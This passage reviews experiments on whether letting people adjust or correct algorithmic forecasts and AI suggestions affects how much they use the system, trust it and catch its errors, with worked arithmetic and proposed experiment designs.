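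The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. People chose their methods, so careful forecasters might have favoured some of them. But people who had used the unchanged model were randomly offered either the limited or the freely adjustable version, and those offered the limited version made smaller errors.

A rough calculation from these figures suggests why adjustability helped in the laboratory study. If 32% of people use the unchanged model and the rest rely on themselves, the average error is 0.32 × 18.2 + 0.68 × 24.5 = 22.5 percentiles. If 76% use the model with limited changes, the error is 0.76 × 17.9 + 0.24 × 24.5 = 19.5. The three-point improvement comes almost entirely from more people choosing the model over their own forecasts. An employer who could apply the unchanged model to every case would do slightly better still, with an error of 18.2, and would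 not need forecasters to accept it.

Small changes do little damage for a mathematical reason. Call the difference between the truth and the model's forecast the correction needed. Then

average squared error after the changes = average squared error of the model + average squared change − 2 × average of (change × correction needed).

If people's changes have nothing to do with the model's mistakes, the last term is about zero and every change adds error. But the added squared error grows with the square of the change, so small changes add little. For example, a hypothetical model with an average squared error of 400 has a typical error of 20 points. Random changes of 5 points raise the squared error to 425 and the typical error to only 20.6, while random changes of 20 points raise them to 800 and 28.3. Limiting the size of changes therefore lets people feel involved with very little loss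 of accuracy.

The last term of the formula also shows that a limit would be a mistake when users know something the model does not. Their changes then tend to match the corrections needed, so large changes can reduce the error. In a study of supply chain companies by Fildes and colleagues, experts' large adjustments improved computer forecasts, while their small adjustments were unnecessary. A 10-percentile limit would block the useful changes and still permit the unnecessary ones, so it could keep users from correcting serious errors.

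Letting people change forecasts without limit can also cancel the benefit of getting them to use the model. In a study that appears in the draft but not in the published article, 1,040 people online ranked states by number of airline passengers and could choose to use a model that was off by 4.3 ranks on average. Among people who could not change its forecasts, 47% chose the model, compared with 75% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to five ranks and 77% of those who could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts as they liked.

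Yet the people who could replace 10 forecasts were not measurably more accurate than those who could make no changes, even though 30% more of them used the model, which was the better forecaster. Those who chose the model moved the 10 changeable forecasts by an average of 4.17 ranks, nearly as much as the model's average error. Those who rejected the model also did unusually badly, perhaps because they were careless forecasters. Even the five-rank limit did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

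### Repeating the experiments

The original team did much of the repeat testing. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the 1,036-person airline study as a direct replication of the 410-person one because they had seen weaker results in similar studies, and they deserve credit for reporting that reason. The effect appeared again. People in the airline task also wanted to modify the model, as in the earlier work, but the gain in accuracy did not reliably recur.

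Logg's airline experiment independently tested what people do before they see any results. It did not test the 2015 paper's main claim, that seeing an algorithm err puts people off. Comparing it with the airline study in the draft gives an indirect hint of this effect. In the draft's study, people knew the model's average error, and 47% chose its forecasts over their own. Logg's participants knew nothing about the model's errors, and 66% chose it. But the payments differed, and Logg's participants were choosing for one forecast instead of 20.

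Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) independently tested the modification effect in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. Their study was a conceptual replication, which tests the same idea with different materials. They registered their plan in advance and analysed data from 280 people, who used the weather, the time and the type of day to predict how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour. Participants made 20 predictions and could earn a bonus of up to £5. They learned that demand averaged 190 bicycles an hour and that the model was off by 80 on average.

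One group could use the model's predictions only as given, a second could adjust them by up to 50 bicycles, and a third could change them freely. As in the original laboratory study, people in the third group did not have to choose. About half the participants also saw graphs of how each factor, such as temperature, affected the model's prediction. The model added up a separate effect for each factor, so the graphs showed exactly how it worked.

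People were again significantly more likely to choose a model that they could adjust. The graphs produced only a modest increase in the share who chose the model, which was not statistically significant. Bohlen and colleagues had wondered whether understanding a model might make people less interested in changing it, or better at changing it, but the effects of the graphs and of adjustability seemed largely independent. Only 180 people faced the choice, 97 with graphs and 83 without, so the study cannot rule out a useful effect of transparency. It does suggest that a limited ability to adjust a model persuades more people to use it than a full view of how it works.

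Bohlen and colleagues also report that 68 of the 280 participants made more accurate predictions than the model, and that 67 of those 68 could see its predictions. They take this as a sign that people with access to the model can find and correct its shortcomings, but luck could explain much of this result. Someone who makes small random changes to the model's 20 predictions will end up slightly more accurate than the model nearly half the time. People working without the model depart much further from its predictions, so they rarely beat it by luck. To separate skill from luck, researchers would need to test whether the same people beat the model again on a second set of predictions.

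## Whether control makes users check or only makes them accept

Control over a system could lead people to check its output, because finding a mistake is more useful to someone who can fix it. It could also just make them comfortable with the output. Someone who knows she can change a forecast may feel in charge of it and accept it without checking.

Either effect could explain why some people in the third study by Dietvorst and colleagues used the model unchanged after a round in which they could modify its forecasts. They may have compared its forecasts with their own judgement and found them better, or they may have just got used to them. Accepting the forecasts did no harm there, because the model was the better forecaster. But a shop worker who gets comfortable with software that mistakes boots for sandals will let more wrong labels through.

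Trust ratings can't settle whether giving users control makes them check recommendations or only makes them accept them, partly because people also rely on systems for reasons other than trust. Ibrahim and colleagues mention saving time and exploring what a system can do.

### What a decisive experiment would need

To find out which effect control has, researchers would need to meet at least three conditions:

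- They know which recommendations are wrong, ideally because they planted the errors.
- They assign people at random to have control or not, and show everyone the same recommendations.
- They report over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

A study of whether control makes people check must meet two further conditions. People without control must still be able to reject a recommendation. Otherwise their over-reliance will be 100% by design, as it was for the forecasters who had to use the model unchanged. Checking must also be optional, because if everyone has to judge every item, the experimenter cannot tell whether control leads people to check more.

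The shoe shop could run such an experiment with the software that proposes the material of each shoe. Every worker could accept or reject a proposal, and could open the supplier's data sheet to check it. Half the workers could also edit the list of features the software uses to recognise suede or leather. For the first week the software would ignore their edits, so both groups would see identical proposals.

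| Effect of control | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Data sheets opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check more | Falls | Stays level or falls | More |
| People get comfortable | Rises | Falls | The same or fewer |
| People get suspicious | Falls | Rises | About the same |

In the second week the edits could take effect, to see whether workers check less once the software has improved.

### When rejecting a suggestion means correcting it

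*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 2,784 participants, met several of these conditions. The researchers planted errors, assigned people to groups at random and reported both error rates. However, they varied how much work it took to reject the AI's suggestions, and everyone could reject them, so the experiment did not compare control with no control.

Participants saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. With each table came a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, such as a company's emissions for 2020, and the participant marked it correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and modelled the errors on ones that language models had made with similar tables. They randomly varied three things:

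- Half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one incorrect.
- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- Half the participants could win a bonus of 75p, on top of a fee of £1.95, by being among the most accurate 10%.

Only the last seven tables counted towards the results. Four of their figures were wrong and three were right.

People who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, both correct and incorrect, so their over-reliance was higher and their under-reliance lower than in the other group. They were slightly more accurate, at 68% against 66%, but that gain was no longer detectable in a statistical model that accounted for age, attitudes and other characteristics. The paper's abstract mentions only the rise in over-reliance, which makes the requirement look worse than it was.

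Whether the fall in under-reliance outweighs the rise in over-reliance depends on how often the system is right. Suppose that, with four wrong figures and three right ones, over-reliance rose by 3 points and accuracy stayed the same. Under-reliance must then have fallen by 4 points. If people reacted the same way to a system that was right 80% of the time, their accuracy would rise by 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 2.6 points. Making rejection more laborious may therefore suit a reliable system whose users reject too much, but it is a bad idea where a missed error does serious harm.

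Beck and colleagues think people were avoiding work. Survey researchers have long known that people give false answers to avoid follow-up questions, and a participant here could avoid the typing by marking a figure correct. Alternatively, people who looked for the right figure may have found that the AI had already given it. That would explain the fall in under-reliance, but not the rise in over-reliance.

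If people were avoiding work, some of them may have noticed an error and accepted it anyway. Correcting takes effort only when a check finds an error, so it adds little to the average effort of checking. For the shop worker with the 20-second check, a correction that took another 30 seconds would cost 10 cents of her time and raise the break-even loss only from $1.67 to $1.77. That would hardly change the behaviour of someone who paid for her own errors. A crowd worker on a flat fee loses no money when she makes an error, so she gains nothing by reporting even one she has already found. The bonus could have changed that, but it made no meaningful difference, perhaps because few people expected to reach the top 10%.

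Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge the suggestions and another correct those the first group flags. In the shoe shop, a button marked "wrong" that requires no further input would have much the same effect.

Control doesn't help users catch errors they can't recognise, and many of the errors that participants missed had little to do with effort. On average, participants spent as long on answers they got wrong as on answers they got right. They caught 82% of the errors in which the AI had garbled the digits and about 77% of those in which it had taken a real figure from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the definitions printed on the screen. In one table, recognising that the AI's figure was right required knowledge of an accounting rule, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

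The quality of the first three suggestions had no detectable effect on what people did afterwards. This conflicts with Nourani and colleagues' finding that early experience of a system's strengths or weaknesses affects later errors. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may have arrived with opinions of AI too firm for three examples to change, or may have judged each table on its own.

### Sceptics and enthusiasts

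Opinions about AI had a clearer effect. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation in a seemingly unrelated survey. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. Beck and colleagues report that these attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics.

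Nobody assigned the attitudes at random, so something correlated with scepticism may have produced the difference. The test also favoured suspicious people, because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong. A participant who rejected everything without looking would have scored 57%, and one who accepted everything would have scored 43%. If the system had been right 95% of the time, the sceptics' habit of rejecting suggestions could easily have made them the less accurate group.

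The 1,554 participants who had not taken the survey behaved much like the half of the survey group that favoured AI. An employer who recruits reviewers without asking about their attitudes may therefore get people who lean towards accepting. Beck and colleagues recommend a mixture of attitudes among reviewers and are particularly wary of letting AI researchers, who tend to like AI, check AI output.

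### What giving feedback does to people's opinion of a system

Kulesza and colleagues predicted that explanations would frustrate people who had no way to correct the system. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) tested this in two experiments with 180 people each. Participants imagined sorting their boss's email and reviewed 20 messages that a classifier had labelled as hockey or baseball. In the first experiment, the classifier had learned from 16 emails and was right about 76% of the time. In the second, it had learned from 200 and was right about 94% of the time.

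Half the participants saw the three words that had most influenced each prediction. A third of them could not give the classifier feedback, a third confirmed or corrected its label, and a third told it which three words it should have used. The classifier did not learn from this feedback during the session, but participants who gave feedback believed it would learn from it once they had reviewed all 20 emails.

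With the weaker classifier, explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, and feedback had the opposite effect. Explanations without feedback were the worst combination, as Kulesza and colleagues had expected, but explanations frustrated people about as much when they could give feedback as when they could not. Participants' comments suggest that the classifier's poor choice of words, which the explanations exposed, frustrated them. With the better classifier, neither feature detectably affected frustration, but people trusted it less when they had to supply words as feedback without seeing an explanation than when they had neither feature.

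People who supplied words to the weaker classifier were more willing to use it than people who could give no feedback, even though they rated it as less able to tell the two sports apart. Their willingness was reasonable if they expected the classifier to learn, and most of them did.

Participants who gave feedback may have expected too much from it. After the first experiment, 82% of them thought the classifier would now correctly classify an email it had previously got wrong, and their predictions for a similar email followed the same pattern. When Smith-Renner and colleagues later applied the feedback, accuracy on new emails rose from 76.5% to 83.6% if people had corrected labels, removing roughly 30% of the errors, and to 86.2% if they had supplied words, removing roughly 41%. Even among participants who gave no feedback, 53% expected the classifier to correct its mistake. One explained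 that "these programs get better as they function and learn algorithms".

A user who believes her feedback has fixed a fault has less reason to look for it. In terms of the checking rule, she underestimates the chance that the system is wrong. Control could therefore increase over-reliance, even if it made people examine the output closely at first. Smith-Renner and colleagues did not test what people would do next, so this is a guess.

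The same calculation also weakens part of the case for explanatory debugging. Feedback from people who had seen explanations was no more useful to the classifier than feedback from people who had not, and the resulting accuracy differed by less than 0.2 percentage points.

### Corrections that lower trust

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) found that correcting a system made people trust it less. The 153 participants reviewed 90 photographs in which a simulated AI had drawn boxes around human faces, with mistakes in 18 of them. Everyone said whether the boxes were right. One group also had to delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones, and believed the AI would learn from this between rounds.

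The people who made corrections trusted the AI less and gave lower estimates of its accuracy than the others did, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed level over the three rounds. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that redrawing the boxes made the mistakes more memorable. Participants may also have resented the extra work.

The experiment gives no evidence that lower trust made people more alert. Both groups had to judge every photograph, so the corrections could not have led anyone to check more. The researchers also excluded anyone who misjudged more than a quarter of the AI's right outputs or more than a quarter of its wrong ones. This is a sensible way to remove careless participants from a study of opinions, but it would also remove the people of most interest to a study of automation bias. Only four people were excluded under this rule, which suggests that the errors were too obvious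 to miss.

Smith-Renner's experiments have a similar limitation, since all the participants told the researchers what each email was really about. Over 90% of their answers were right and 1% were wrong, whether or not they had control.

It is not clear why feedback raised trust in one case and lowered it in the other. Smith-Renner's participants rated the weaker classifier while expecting it to improve. Honeycutt's participants had already seen two supposed updates and were still correcting mistakes. But their trust was lower even when the AI did become more accurate, so disappointment cannot fully explain the difference.

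A follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), makes the loss of trust look less certain. Its first experiment combined some of the 2020 data with data from new participants, 107 people in all, and separated the effect of redrawing boxes from that of believing the AI was learning. The belief had no detectable effect on any of the measures. People who redrew boxes were more inclined to think the AI had got worse, but they did not trust it significantly less or rate its accuracy significantly lower. The abstract nevertheless reports that trust fell in this kind of task, which matches the 2020 result but not the new analysis.

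The other two experiments used a classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and was right 80% of the time. One had 144 crowd workers as participants and the other had 94 computing students. Some gave no feedback, some corrected the labels, and some also chose the five words that should have decided each label. The amount of control made no detectable difference to participants' trust in the classifier or their estimates of its accuracy.

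All the groups came to think that the text classifier was improving, although its accuracy never changed. In the face experiment, all the groups had thought that the AI was getting worse. Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to the feedback, because the position of a face is a matter of fact while the choice of the best five words is partly a matter of opinion. They acknowledge that they never varied how subjective the feedback was within one task. The text classifier also showed its reasons, unlike the face detector. If reading a system's reasons slowly persuades people that it is getting better, they might also start to accept more of its errors, but nobody counted the errors they accepted.

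### Control over how a model is built

Besides influencing a system's output or what it learns from corrections, people can have a say before a model makes any predictions. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* (2023), Cheng and Chouldechova distinguish outcome control, a say in how a model's predictions are used in a decision, from process control, a choice of the model's input factors and learning algorithm. They repeated an earlier experiment on outcome control and ran new ones on process control, recruiting paid participants through two online marketplaces.

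They only partly confirmed the earlier finding that outcome control makes people more willing to use a model, and they pointed out problems in reproducing it. Process control had mixed effects. Choosing the learning algorithm made people more willing to use the model, but changing its input factors did not. *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), their earlier workshop paper, also reports that involving people in the process does not always help. Combining process and outcome control was no better than having just one.

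Oddly, only the choice of algorithm mattered. Most people know little about learning algorithms but may have sensible views on which facts about a case are relevant. If they had valued control as a way to put their knowledge into the model, we would expect the choice of factors to appeal to them more. It seems more likely that they liked being involved. Either way, the experiments tested whether people were willing to use a model, not whether they would notice its mistakes.

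Research on business forecasting is slightly more favorable to process control. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), people who can choose the forecasting model or its settings may be more satisfied and make fewer changes to its forecasts later. They do not always choose the best model, but they often avoid the worst ones, which suggests that they evaluate the options. The fall in later changes is harder to interpret, because it could mean that people stop making needless small changes or that they stop correcting serious errors.

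### Editing drafts, code and labels

Someone who receives a draft from a chatbot has complete control over it, because she can change any word, but we can't tell from this whether she looks for mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a programmer who accepts generated code with a security flaw she knew how to avoid. They add that a language model's answer can be partly right, which makes over-reliance harder to measure than when the output is a single label.

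The number of edits people make to a draft is a poor measure of how well they checked it. Suppose a chatbot drafts a product description that contains ten factual claims, two of them wrong. One worker rewrites eight sentences to improve the style and leaves both errors in. Another changes only two words and corrects both errors. Measured by the share of wrong claims accepted, the first worker's over-reliance is 100% and the second's is zero. The first may also feel that she has reviewed the draft thoroughly because she worked on nearly every sentence. An experiment on edited drafts should therefore plant errors and report both the share of wrong claims that remain and the share of right claims that people make wrong.

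Companies that have people correct machine-made labels often judge quality by how much the reviewers agree. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate quality, because reviewers who all see the same wrong suggestion may all accept it. They cite Fort and Sagot, who found that errors in corrected machine labels are more systematic than errors in labels people make from scratch. If three shop workers all confirm a wrongly suggested label, "sandal", the shop may train its next system on that unanimous label, and the system will learn the mistake.

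### Who is right when the user disagrees

Designers of forecasting software can limit how far users may change a forecast. This can reduce the damage when a user wrongly changes a good forecast, but it can also stop a user from fully correcting a badly wrong one.

| Invented example | System wrong | User wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System's forecast | 80 | 40 |
| Truth | 40 | 40 |
| User's belief | 45 | 70 |
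| Error if the user can't change the forecast | 40 | 0 |
| Error if she can change it by up to 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Error if she can change it freely | 5 | 30 |

In the first case, the cap limits a good correction. The user moves the forecast to 70, as far as the cap allows, and is still off by 30, while free choice would have left an error of 5. In the second case, the cap limits a bad correction by holding the user to 50, which reduces the error from 30 to 10.

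Suppose that all her disagreements with the system look like one of these two cases, and that she is right in a share q of them. Her average error is then

- 40q if she can't change the forecast,
- 10 + 20q with the cap, and
- 30 − 25q with free choice.

With these numbers, the cap never gives the lowest average error. Forbidding changes beats it whenever she is right less than half the time, and allowing any change beats it whenever she is right more than about 44% of the time. Forbidding changes is the best option if she is right less than about 46% of the time, and allowing any change is best above that.

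A cap is more useful where large errors do disproportionate harm. If the harm grows with the square of the error, so that an error of 30 is nine times as bad as an error of 10, the cap is the best of the three whenever the user is right between about 13% and 48% of the time. A cap may also make people more willing to use the model, since Dietvorst and colleagues found that people may refuse to use one they can't change at all.

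In the first case, the user has caught the error but the interface has stopped her from fixing it. An experimenter who saw only her final forecast of 70 might conclude that she had deferred to the system, so researchers should also record what users believe. A designer could keep the cap for ordinary changes but let her refer a case to a colleague when she thinks the forecast is wildly wrong.

### Which kinds of control help people catch errors

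| Kind of control | Effect on use or opinions | Effect on catching errors |
|---|---|---|
| Changing forecasts within a limit | More people choose the model and like the process | No sign of better detection; accuracy rose because more people used the model |
| Changing forecasts freely | Similar | Participants' changes made forecasts worse, though experts' large changes have helped in supply chains |
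| Telling a classifier which words matter | More willingness to use a weak classifier | Better classifiers, but nobody measured acceptance of errors |
| Correcting single outputs | Less frustration in one task, less trust in another | Not tested, because everyone had to judge every item |
| Choosing the learning algorithm | More willingness to use the model | Not measured |
| Rejecting a suggestion without having to correct it | Not measured | Fewer wrong suggestions accepted, but more right ones rejected |

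Only the last row comes from an experiment that randomly varied a feature of this kind and reported both error rates. In that experiment, making rejection easier seems to have made people more willing to reject suggestions, but not clearly better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The evidence that control makes people use or like a system more is much stronger than the evidence that it makes them check the system's suggestions.

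Control looks most promising for users who have knowledge the system lacks, such as the child-welfare staff and the supply chain experts. They already have a way to recognise an error, and control lets them correct it. Being able to change the output does not show users without such knowledge which outputs need changing.
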